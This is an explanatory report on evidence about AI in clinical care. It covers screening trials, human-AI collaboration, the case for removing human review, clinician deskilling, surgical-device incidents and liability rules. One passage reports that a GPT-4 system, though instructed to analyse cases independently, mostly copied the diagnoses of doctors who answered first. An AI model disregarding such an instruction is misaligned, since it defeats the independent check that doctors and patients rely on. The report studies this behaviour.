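An extra reader is most useful if it works independently. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the ScreenTrustCAD study, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. A high AI score sent the case to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it. The three readers together did better than the usual two.

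Some eye screening already leaves the decision to software. Sánchez describes a trial in which a system examined 900 people for eye damage from diabetes without a specialist checking its results at the visit. Its sensitivity was 87.2%, so it would miss about 13 of every 100 people with the condition, and its specificity was 90.7%. Both figures met the targets agreed with the US Food and Drug Administration.

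The researchers Pranav Rajpurkar and Eric Topol want radiology departments to more often give the AI and the radiologist different parts of the work. They argue that this avoids both automation bias and its opposite, ignoring the AI, according to Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’*.

### The MASAI breast-screening trial

The strongest evidence on sorting cases by risk comes from MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), a Swedish randomised trial with about 106,000 women. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in European screening programmes. Four sites in southwest Sweden randomly assigned women to this double reading or to reading with Transpara, a commercial AI system, between April 2021 and December 2022. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström,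 Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes the workflow.

Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of examinations at each score. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 or more, Transpara also marked suspicious areas, but the radiologists were told to display the marks only after reading the images themselves. They were also told to recall every woman in the top 1% for risk for further tests, unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

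| | With AI | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Women recalled for tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings | 82 | 93 |

Screening with AI found 29% more cancers per woman screened and took 44% fewer readings. Most of the extra cancers were small invasive tumours that had not reached the lymph nodes. False positives were about equally common with and without AI (1.5% and 1.4%), and women recalled in the AI group were more likely to have cancer (30% against 26%).

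### Why cancers between screenings matter

Finding more cancers does not prove that the radiologists missed fewer dangerous ones. Women whose scans look clear don't have biopsies, so missed cancers stay hidden at first. Some of the extra cancers might also have grown too slowly to ever cause harm, and detecting such cancers is called overdiagnosis.

An interval cancer is one diagnosed after a clear screening and before the next one is due. Some grow quickly from almost nothing, but radiologists could have spotted an estimated 20% to 30% of them on the earlier mammogram, according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026). Because MASAI assigned women at random, fast-growing new cancers should have been about equally common in both groups. A large excess of interval cancers in the AI group would therefore have suggested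 that its radiologists were missing more. Missed cancers were a real danger because about nine in ten examinations had only one reader, a radiologist who knew that the AI had not given the examination its highest score.

Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report the final results after two years of follow-up. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided in advance to accept AI-supported screening as no worse if the trial ruled out an increase of 20% or more in this rate. The upper limit of 1.18 just met that standard. ecancer describes the result as a 12% reduction, but the difference could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.41). The AI group also had fewer invasive interval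 cancers (75 against 89) and fewer large ones (38 against 48), which is encouraging, but the trial did not formally test these differences.

Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of screen-detected and interval cancers, so overdiagnosis can raise it. If all 76 extra cancers found with AI had been harmless, and the AI group had had the same 93 interval cancers as the group without AI, its sensitivity would have been 338 ÷ 431, or 78.4%.

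Counting both kinds, doctors diagnosed 65 more cancers in the AI group. If AI found these cancers early, the next screening rounds should find fewer in that group, but if they find just as many, overdiagnosis becomes more likely. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the lowest-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts, the kind most likely to be harmless, so overdiagnosis probably doesn't explain all of the 65. As Sánchez notes, none of the trial's analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

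MASAI used one AI system, one make of mammography machine and fairly experienced radiologists, but screening programmes in Germany and Denmark also found more cancers with AI. In the German national programme, screening found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. In the Danish programme, the rate rose from 7.0 to 8.2 with AI, while false positives fell. Neither programme assigned women at random, so other differences may have contributed to the higher detection rates.

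MASAI also had no group that relied on AI alone. It shows that when an AI sorts the examinations, one radiologist instead of two can safely read most of them, but it doesn't show whether that one radiologist is necessary.

### Whether the doctor or the AI should go first

MASAI's radiologists read the images before seeing the AI's marks, a common precaution against anchoring. Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested the order directly in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, with 70 American doctors and a version of GPT-4 set up for collaboration. One group saw the AI's diagnoses before answering, while the other answered first and could revise after seeing the AI's opinion. In both groups, the system compared the doctor's diagnoses with its own and commented on each.

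| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors before seeing the AI | 75% |
| Doctor first, then AI | 82% |
| AI first, then doctor | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The 3-point gap between the two orders could be due to chance. But doctors who saw the AI first scored about 9 points higher on the most practical part of the task, the final diagnosis and next steps, and that difference was statistically significant. This result and the finding by Xu and colleagues that seeing an AI's answer first makes doctors more vulnerable to its errors can both be true, because anchoring on an AI helps when the AI is usually right, as it was here, and harms when it is wrong. Everett and colleagues did not plant errors, so their trial can't show how much answering first protects doctors from them.

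The AI also anchored on the doctors' answers. Doctors who answered first pasted their answers into the system along with the case. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of the doctor-first cases and 3% of the AI-first ones, even though the AI had been instructed to analyse the case independently. A second opinion loses much of its value if it copies the first. In a safer design, the AI would finish its analysis before receiving the doctor's answer, and the doctor would see that analysis only after committing to an answer.

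Both groups did much better than the doctors in Goh and colleagues' trial, who gained almost nothing from using ordinary GPT-4 on the same cases. The structured comparison may explain the difference, though the later doctors also had more experience with AI. The 75% comes from the doctor-first group's initial answers, so some of that group's improvement may have come from taking a second look at the case.

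### Software that saved time without raising accuracy

The 2026 ALLIANCE trial shows how much reconsidering a diagnosis can improve its accuracy. Johannes Knitza and colleagues asked 82 doctors in Germany and Norway to diagnose three difficult rheumatology cases, then to reconsider with help. Half used Prof. Valmed, an LLM system certified for medical use in the European Union, and half used conventional sources. According to Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors’ diagnostic accuracy* (2026), accuracy rose from 22.2% to 33.3% with the software and from 23.3% to 35.0% with conventional sources. Without the second group for comparison, the 11-point gain in the first would have looked like an effect of the software.

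Doctors with the software took 94 seconds per case, and the others took 206. Saving nearly two minutes without losing accuracy would be valuable on a busy ward, but three cases are too few to rule out a modest loss. MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) reports that the software, Prof. Valmed, was also right 33.3% of the time on its own, so doctors could have gained little accuracy by simply following its first choice. Only about a quarter of the doctors were rheumatologists.

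The doctors themselves were overconfident. Before using the software, their average confidence was 39% and their accuracy was 22%. Afterwards, the figures were 57% and 33%, so the gap grew from 17 to 24 percentage points. It also grew for doctors using conventional sources. A rule that sends a case for further review only when the doctor feels unsure would miss many of these errors.

### When two are better than the better one

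An AI can help a doctor even when the pair does no better than the AI alone. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) analysed 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

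The result depended on who was better to begin with. When people were better than the AI, the pair beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54. Two tasks from one of the studies show the pattern:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

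Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at telling when the AI is wrong. People who judge hotel reviews correctly only 55% of the time, for example, have little basis for overruling the AI.

These experiments mostly predate modern LLMs. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, updated the analysis with 420 papers on generative AI and found much the same pattern. People working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.35. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the data, with only small human checks. Few of the experiments measured the AI by itself, so the estimate of the loss uses only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons.

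Nearly all the experiments in the 2024 analysis had a person make the final decision after seeing the AI's advice. Only three gave people and AI separate parts of the task. In the 2026 update, pairs did better when they divided the work, although the experiments with divided work may also have differed in other ways. The losses are therefore evidence against having a person review every answer from a better AI, but weaker evidence about dividing the cases between them.

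### The case for removing human review

Ezekiel Emanuel and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion in their August 2026 essay, *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* They argue that if an AI is consistently better than doctors at a task, doctors who review its work will introduce more errors than they correct, so patients would be safer without the review. They expect autonomous AI to be ready for some medical work by 2030.

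Their premise has good support. Besides the 2024 meta-analysis, Medical Economics reports that they cite a review of 52 clinical studies in which doctors working with AI did no better than AI alone. Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) reports that John Whyte, the American Medical Association's chief executive, replied by asking whether anyone with chest pain would want "to be treated by an LLM". Many people would not, which is a reason to have a doctor at the bedside, but it doesn't show that the doctor should overrule a more accurate diagnosis from an AI.

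A better reply, which Ranji makes in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians"*, is that most of the evidence measures steps such as making a diagnosis or following a guideline, often with simulated patients. In a randomised trial in Kenyan clinics, an LLM improved the records of diagnoses and treatment plans but did not reduce treatment failures. Some comparisons also put the doctors at a disadvantage. In one that Emanuel and colleagues cite, a Microsoft system reached the right diagnosis about four times as often as doctors who had no access to colleagues, textbooks or the internet.

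Ranji's objection applies to some tasks more than others. Emanuel and colleagues also cite a trial in which patients with diabetes used a voice-based AI to adjust their insulin. They reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 under ordinary care. The trial involved real patients, and blood sugar readings quickly show whether a dose is working, whereas there is no such check when an AI rules out a rare cancer.

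Keeping a human reviewer is not always the cautious choice. Toro-Tobon (2026), in *Clinician in the loop*, argues that patients can't rely on clinicians' review as a failsafe, and that requiring it moves responsibility for safety from developers to doctors. Reviewers often fail to correct errors, which supports the first point.

The argument for removing review is sound for tasks where tests with real patients have shown that the AI does better alone than with a reviewer. Few medical tasks have such evidence. A better overall average is also not enough, because an AI that beats doctors on common cases may do worse on unusual ones, which should still go to a doctor. A hospital could start by removing review for a narrow group, such as the mammograms with the lowest risk scores, and count serious errors separately from harmless ones.

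A hospital that stops reviewing such cases also loses a way to notice when the AI gets worse. It can keep checking by having doctors read a random sample without seeing the AI's answers, and investigating any disagreements. By the rule of three, 300 cases without an error would rule out error rates above about 1%, but only if someone can establish the right answer in each case. In breast screening, a cancer registry can eventually reveal tumours in women whose scans no radiologist read, but some of those women will have waited up to two years for a diagnosis.

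## Whether professionals keep the skill that checking needs

Radiologists can find an AI's errors by reading a random sample of mammograms without it, but only if they can still read mammograms well by themselves. That skill depends on practice, and the AI takes over the work that provides the practice. The MASAI workflow needed 44% fewer readings, so if a screening programme adopted it and kept all its radiologists, each would have 44% fewer mammograms to practise on.

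A modest loss of skill can make review harmful. The doctor in the earlier example follows 95% of the correct advice from an AI that is right 90% of the time. If she corrects half of the AI's errors, together they are right 90.5% of the time. If lack of practice means she corrects only 30%, they are right 88.5% of the time. That two-point drop is easy to miss, but it means patients would do better with the AI alone.

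Skills fade over time. *Microsurgical skill decay in novices one year after training* found that, a year after a microsurgery course, novices had kept about 76% of their gain in speed but only 60% of their gain in quality ratings. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes accountants who had used an automated, non-AI system for more than a decade. When they lost it, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

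### The Polish colonoscopy study

The best-known evidence on how AI affects professionals' skills comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor called an endoscopist inspects the bowel with a camera on a flexible tube. The doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can analyse the live video and mark possible growths on the screen. The usual measure of an endoscopist's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma.

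Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021. It was then switched on for some days and off for others as part of a randomised trial. The researchers compared colonoscopies from the three months before the software arrived with those from AI-free days in the three months after. They left out each centre's first 100 procedures with the software in place, to give doctors time to get used to it.

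| | Colonoscopies | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, days without it | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, days with it | 734 | 25.3% |

Detection without AI fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged almost 28 years of experience. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to the software become less motivated and focused when they work without it.

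Even with AI, the doctors found adenomas in fewer patients than they had before it was introduced, although the difference could be due to chance. Someone who saw only the last two rows of the table would conclude that AI raised detection by 3 points. Budzyń and colleagues therefore suggest that some randomised trials have overstated AI's benefit, because the doctors in the comparison group had already got worse.

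### What else could explain the drop

The software was on or off at random, so days with and without it are comparable. But nobody randomised when it was introduced, so anything else that changed that winter could have lowered the detection rate.

The centres' workload also rose, from 795 colonoscopies in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Poland had suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, argues in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that tired or hurried doctors may have missed more growths. If so, the heavier workload could have cut the detection rate from 28.4% to 22.4%, and the software could have raised it by 3 percentage points when it was on.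 The figures fit this explanation as well as they fit a loss of skill. Records of how long doctors spent inspecting each bowel might have helped to separate the two, but the researchers had none.

The patients also changed, though age can't explain much of the drop. Doctors found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over and 14.8% of younger ones, so the share of older patients would have had to fall by about 29 percentage points to lower the overall rate by 6 points. The median age fell only from 62 to 59, and the drop in detection remained after adjusting for age and sex. Unmeasured differences are harder to rule out, because the researchers did not know why more than a third of the patients had come.

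*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) points to another objection, that other measures of detection did not fall significantly. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because the number of adenomas found per colonoscopy fell from 0.54 to 0.43, or by about a fifth, much the same proportion as the detection rate. The number of advanced adenomas did not change, but these were so rare that the study could have missed a large decline.

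Osmani also doubts that doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may have changed their habits instead. That is plausible, but patients are no better off if their doctors have kept the skill but stopped looking carefully. The difference matters more for fixing the problem, since a habit may be quicker to reverse than a loss of skill.

Researchers could settle the cause by randomly giving AI to some endoscopists and not others for several months, then comparing how both groups perform without it during the same weeks. A busy winter, for example, would then affect both groups equally. Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised trials and describe their study as a source of hypotheses.

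### Contrary results from Norway and Japan

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each endoscopist worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. (Yuichi Mori was also an author of the Polish study.) The table gives the share of colonoscopies in which they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

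| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group was significantly worse after the AI was gone. But the result for experienced doctors does not rule out a fall to about 23%, which would be nearly as large a loss as the Polish one. AI had not helped these doctors, so they may have paid it little attention and had no chance to become dependent on it. The measure also excludes small growths, which make up many of the additional growths found with AI.

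The Polish doctors were also still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear once doctors stop using AI. That would be reassuring about permanent damage, but less so for a hospital whose software fails suddenly, because its doctors might have to work without AI before their skill returns.

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura et al., 2025) compared 4,712 colonoscopies over three years at a Japanese centre that had AI in half of its examination rooms. Detection did not decline in the rooms without AI. However, doctors may have improved with experience over the three years, which could have hidden a loss of skill. Together, the colonoscopy studies make skill loss a reasonable worry but don't establish that it happens.

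### Losing a skill and never gaining it

Experienced doctors can lose a skill, and trainees who have always worked with AI may never gain it. The Medical Republic's *The GP AI learning dilemma* traces the term for the trainees' problem, "never-skilling", to a June 2026 article in *Nature Medicine*. *AI as Teammate* (2026) describes skill loss as easier to detect, because a person's earlier assessments show what they could once do. Trainees who never learned the skill have no such record, and good results with AI can hide the fact that they lack it.

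The Norwegian trial provides some of the best evidence on trainees. Its less experienced doctors found more polyps while the AI was on, but after adjustment for differences between patients, their results without it were almost the same as at the start. The trial therefore found little sign that using AI had improved or weakened their own ability to find polyps. Some of these doctors did very few colonoscopies in the last phase, one of them only 14, so the trial could have missed a modest effect. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* reports that randomised trials also show trainees detecting more adenomas with AI, but these results measure the trainee and the software together.

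Experiments outside medicine give more cause for concern. Lenharo describes a trial by the AI company Anthropic in which 52 software engineers did a basic coding task, half of them with an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, the engineers who had used AI scored 50% on average and the rest scored 67%. The AI group did particularly badly on questions about finding errors in code, which is the skill a reviewer needs most. The quiz measured what people learned from a single task, so it can't show how a career with AI would affect them.

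AI can also help people learn a skill. *Artificial intelligence in radiology education* describes a trial with 12 radiology residents learning to classify breast ultrasound images. Those who learned with diagnostic software scored 52, compared with 54 for those who had an expert teacher and 38 for those who studied alone. According to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), the effects of AI on unaided ability range from clearly negative to clearly positive. The most likely explanation is that people learn when they do the thinking themselves, but none of the studies the paper reviewed had randomly varied who did the thinking.

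### What happened to pilots

Autopilots took over most of the flying on airliners long before AI reached hospitals. In 2016, Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Jürgen Hoermann reported on 126 airline pilots who flew an approach by hand in a simulator. Recent practice predicted a pilot's precision better than total flying experience did. Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori cite this research in their reply to letters about the Polish study.

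Some skills last longer than others. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and found that their hand-eye control was mostly intact. The pilots had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising that an instrument had failed. Recognising a failed instrument is close to what a doctor has to do when an AI is wrong.

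The US Federal Aviation Administration urged airlines in 2013 to let pilots fly by hand more often. Since 2019 it has also required simulator practice in several manual skills, including departures and arrivals, recovery from a stall and flying without reliable airspeed readings. Neither experiment tested whether this amount of practice is enough. Practice may help endoscopists less than pilots, because an endoscopist who misses an adenoma usually gets no feedback, while a simulator shows pilots at once how far they have strayed from the correct path.

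### Skills that may safely lapse

Some professionals think certain skills are not worth preserving. Tanner (2026), in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, quotes the surgeon Nabil Chehade, who used to worry about how younger colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would deal with complications, since they did not know how to open the abdomen. He says that 15 or 20 years later they don't need that skill, because the technology now lets surgeons handle many complications without open surgery. This is one surgeon's recollection and comes with no data, but professions have abandoned skills before without obvious harm.

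Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) make a similar case in a letter about the Polish study. They describe a "skill reallocation" in which endoscopists might spend less effort scanning every frame for polyps and more on exposing hidden parts of the bowel or deciding what to do about a growth. They argue that this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities doctors need when the AI is missing, faulty or misleading.

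A skill can therefore lapse safely if the system that replaces it is dependable and people have another way to detect its errors. Keyhole surgery comes close to meeting both conditions because surgeons practise the new technique constantly and can often see bleeding on the screen. Polyp software is a harder case because it can become unavailable in a cyberattack or computer failure, and nothing on the screen alerts the doctor when it fails to mark a growth. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* reports that the software's benefits are smaller or inconsistent for sessile serrated lesions, another kind of growth that can become cancerous. Doctors who looked only where the software pointed would miss many of these lesions.

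Old skills can also be useful when a system turns out to be wrong. For example, the engineers who replaced the Sleipner platform could design by hand instead of waiting for corrected software. Doctors at the Polish centres did no better with AI than they had before it arrived, so the centres would have had little reason to let them lose the skill of detecting unaided.

### Remedies and the evidence for them

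Mori told Lenharo that there is "no established solution" to skill loss. The most common proposal is regular sessions without AI. Van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to schedule these during routine work or in simulation, and to record performance with and without AI separately. Cancer clinicians interviewed for *Perceptions of Health Care Professionals on the Integration and Use of AI* suggested doing a set amount of work without AI, and having younger doctors redo the AI's work.

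In the Polish study, doctors still did 47% of their colonoscopies without AI after the software arrived. If AI caused the drop in detection, regular work without it did not prevent the drop. Practice without AI may also need to include feedback, for example by using recorded examinations in which experts have already marked every growth.

Separate records are useful for a department but not for judging one doctor. A hospital would need about 820 unaided colonoscopies before the change and 820 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%. Few endoscopists would do that many without AI in a year.

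Planted test cases measure the reviewer's skill more directly. Airport security software already inserts images of fake weapons into X-rays of real bags and tells the screener afterwards. A hospital could mix wrong AI outputs into a radiologist's work and correct them before they affect a patient. If a system makes one error a week and the hospital plants another each workday, the radiologist sees six errors a week and has more reason to stay alert. Researchers have planted errors to measure automation bias, but those experiments did not test whether repeated practice preserves skill.

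Hospitals can have trainees learn a task before they get AI help with it. In AMA's *Resident physicians are using health AI tools. Now what?*, a medical educator asks whether residents should show that they can write a clinical note before AI writes one for them. The evidence for this approach is indirect and mostly concerns how much help people get, not when they get it. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes an experiment in which high-school students practised mathematics with AI. Students with unrestricted help did better during practice but scored lower when they later worked without it, while a tutor designed to guide students largely avoided this harm. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), people who received feedback on how they were using an AI assistant later did about as well without it as people who had never had one. Neither design left people better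 at the task than ordinary practice would have.

The less experienced doctors in Norway had each done at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial began, and most did about 100 more before the AI was switched on. So they had learned the basic skill before they used AI, which may be why they kept it. The trial can't show what happens to a doctor who uses AI from her first colonoscopy.

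## Injury, liability and the duty to check

A surgeon who misjudges the position of an instrument can injure a patient within seconds, whereas an endoscopist who misses a growth may find it at the next colonoscopy. TruDi is a navigation system that shows ear, nose and throat surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. In 2021 its seller, Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced that it had added machine learning to the software. TruDi now identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points the surgeon chooses.

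Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026) counted the reports about TruDi that reached the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In TruDi's first three years or so on the market, before the change, the FDA received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. Since then it has received unconfirmed reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events, including injuries to at least ten people between late 2021 and November 2025. Most of the injury reports alleged that TruDi had misinformed surgeons about where their instruments were. One surgeon reportedly punctured the base of a patient's skull, and two patients reportedly had strokes after damage to a major artery.

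Both stroke patients have sued in Texas. Erin Ralph had a blocked sinus widened with a small balloon in June 2022. She alleges that TruDi "misled and misdirected" the surgeon, Marc Dean, and that an injury to her carotid artery led to a clot and a stroke. Donna Fernihough had a stroke after Dean performed the same procedure on her in May 2023. She alleges that Acclarent added AI to TruDi as a marketing tool even though Dean had warned of unresolved problems, and that it aimed for only 80% accuracy in some of the new technology. Acclarent paid Dean more than $550,000 in consulting fees between 2014 and 2024. Reuters could not verify the suits' allegations or establish whether Dean gave the warning.

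Acclarent denies the allegations in both suits and says it distributed TruDi but did not design or manufacture it. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, told Reuters that no credible evidence connects TruDi or its AI with any of the alleged injuries. Both suits were ongoing when Reuters published its report.

### What incident reports can show

TruDi reports rose roughly ninefold, from fewer than three a year to about 25. To work out whether the risk to patients rose too, an investigator needs to know how many operations there were. If surgeons used TruDi 2,000 times a year both before and after the change, the rate would have risen from 1.3 reports per thousand operations to 12.5. But if the new features made TruDi popular and its use rose from 2,000 to 20,000 operations a year, the rate would have fallen slightly, to 1.25 per thousand.

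A higher rate would still not prove that AI was the cause. Hospital staff may report more problems with a product they know is new, and the FDA sometimes receives several reports about one incident. Surgeons may also have used the improved system on more difficult patients. Damage to the carotid artery is a rare but known complication of sinus surgery, so some patients would have suffered it with the old software or with none. An investigator would have to compare similar operations with and without the AI.

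Reports about AI devices often don't concern the AI. Reuters found at least 1,401 reports between 2021 and October 2025 about products on the FDA's list of AI devices, and only 115 (8%) mentioned a problem with software, algorithms or programming. The true share could be higher, because a surgeon whose instrument ends up in the wrong place may be unable to tell a software error from a slip of the hand. In 16 other reports, Medtronic heart monitors allegedly missed abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed all 16 and concluded its device had missed only one, but it declined to explain each incident fully, so outsiders can't check that conclusion.

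Recalls allow a slightly better comparison. Researchers from Johns Hopkins, Georgetown and Yale linked 60 AI devices to 182 recalls and found that 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, about twice the rate for all devices authorised under similar rules. But a recall doesn't necessarily mean the AI was at fault, since a company may recall an AI device for a problem such as a faulty cable.

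The TruDi reports are good grounds for an investigation. If the scans and tracking data from the operations still exist, engineers could run them through the old and new software to see whether they show the instruments in different places.

### What a surgeon can check during an operation

Navigation systems of this kind match the patient's head to a CT scan and then track the tip of an instrument. A surgeon can test the match by touching an easily seen landmark, such as the front of the nasal septum, and looking at where the tip appears on the screen. If the displayed position is off by 4 millimetres, the surgeon can repeat the matching or stop using the system. The surgeon needs to repeat the test because the head or a sensor can move. Before the operation, the surgeon can also check on the scan whether the software has labelled the anatomy correctly.

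These output checks take little time, but they are weakest where a mistake is most dangerous. The match can be accurate at the front of the nose and several millimetres off near the carotid artery, which the surgeon can't safely touch to check. The surgeon's camera shows only the surface of the tissue, and a wire or balloon may go beyond its view. A court filing shows that Ralph's lawyer cited Dean's records as evidence that Dean did not realise how close he was to the artery. A protective order covers the records, so Reuters could not review them. Even if the lawyer's account is accurate, it does not establish that the display was wrong, or which checks Dean made.

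### Rules for doctors

The FDA does not require testing on patients for most AI devices, though surgeons might assume that somebody has already done it. Alexander Everhart, an expert on device regulation, told Reuters that makers usually satisfy the rules by citing earlier devices that had no AI. Much of the checking therefore falls to the user. Toro-Tobon says that the FDA, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review AI outputs before acting on them.

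In April 2024 the Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license American doctors, adopted a policy on AI. The policy, which Ashoo quotes, gives doctors the final responsibility when they use AI and expects them to answer for harm that results. It accepts that a physician may be unable to explain how a complex system reached its recommendation, but still requires her to interpret the output and justify her decision.

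In the United States, whether the FDA regulates a program as a medical device can also depend on whether a doctor can check its advice. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that advises clinicians is exempt from the rules for devices if, among other conditions, the clinician can independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on the software. A program that recommends a lower dose, shows the kidney result behind the advice and cites the guideline could qualify. Software that analyses medical images, such as a network that scores mammograms, is a device whatever it displays. In its 2022 guidance, the FDA also treated software for urgent decisions as a device, because it considered people in a hurry more prone to automation bias.

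The FDA loosened this guidance in January 2026. Under the 2022 version, the agency expected exempt software to offer a choice of options. It now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The software must still be intended to let clinicians review its recommendations independently, but the developer does not have to show that clinicians who do so catch the wrong ones. For software that falls outside the device rules, the Minnesota Medical Association (2026) finds no national policy on development or adoption.

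The European Union's AI Act puts part of the duty on makers. Article 14 requires them to design high-risk systems that people can oversee effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, disregard the output and stop the system. A hospital using such a system must assign oversight to someone with the necessary training and authority. The Act is fairer than the medical boards' policy, because a maker has to make checking possible before a doctor has to do it. However, Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that the overseer should catch.

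These duties were due to take effect in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date is for AI in products that already need safety approval under other EU laws, as many medical devices do.

### The engineer's seal

In the United States, a licensed engineer who seals a drawing takes professional responsibility for it. The code of ethics of the National Society of Professional Engineers forbids members to sign plans not prepared under their direction and control. The society's ethics board applied this rule to AI in Case 24-02, in which an engineer used AI-assisted software to produce design documents and gave them only a cursory review. The client found misaligned dimensions and missing safety features. The board held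 that the engineer had failed to exercise proper control over the work, though it did not object to the use of the software.

British structural engineers have less specific guidance. Lockhart (2026) writes in *Digital reflections*, for the Institution of Structural Engineers, that members are adopting digital tools quickly but often lack structured guidance on using them. The institution reviewed more than 900 reports from a confidential safety scheme and found that 43% involved digital processes. Calculation errors accounted for 22% of all reports, errors in digital building models for 13% and misuse of monitoring methods for 8%. These figures cover digital tools in general, not AI specifically. They also have the same weakness as the TruDi reports, because nobody knows how many designs used the same tools without trouble. The institution has responded with a database of software and a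 growing library of technical guidance.

An engineer's duty to check is demanding, but engineers can usually fulfill it. The designers of the Sleipner platform could have checked the shear in its walls by hand in a few minutes. A doctor who has an AI system's cancer score and a normal-looking mammogram has no similar calculation for checking the score.

### Lawsuits for following AI and for rejecting it

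A patient who sues a doctor for negligence generally has to show that the doctor was at fault and caused her harm. Fault means falling below the standard of care, roughly what a reasonably competent doctor would have done. AJMC's *FAQs About AI in Radiology* (2026) explains that American law still places this liability mainly on physicians when AI is involved. Hospitals may share it, and software vendors have limited exposure.

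Toro-Tobon describes a specialist who examines a patient's thyroid by ultrasound and sees a harmless cyst. An AI tool marks it as highly suspicious. The doctor can be blamed whichever she believes:

| | The lump is cancer | The lump is a harmless cyst |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor follows the AI | Patient gets treatment | Patient may complain of a needless biopsy |
| Doctor overrules the AI | Patient may sue over the delay | No harm, but the doctor has to document her reasons |

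A patient could complain about a needless biopsy or a delayed cancer diagnosis, but the delay usually does far more harm. A doctor who thinks mainly about lawsuits will therefore follow an AI system's cancer alert.

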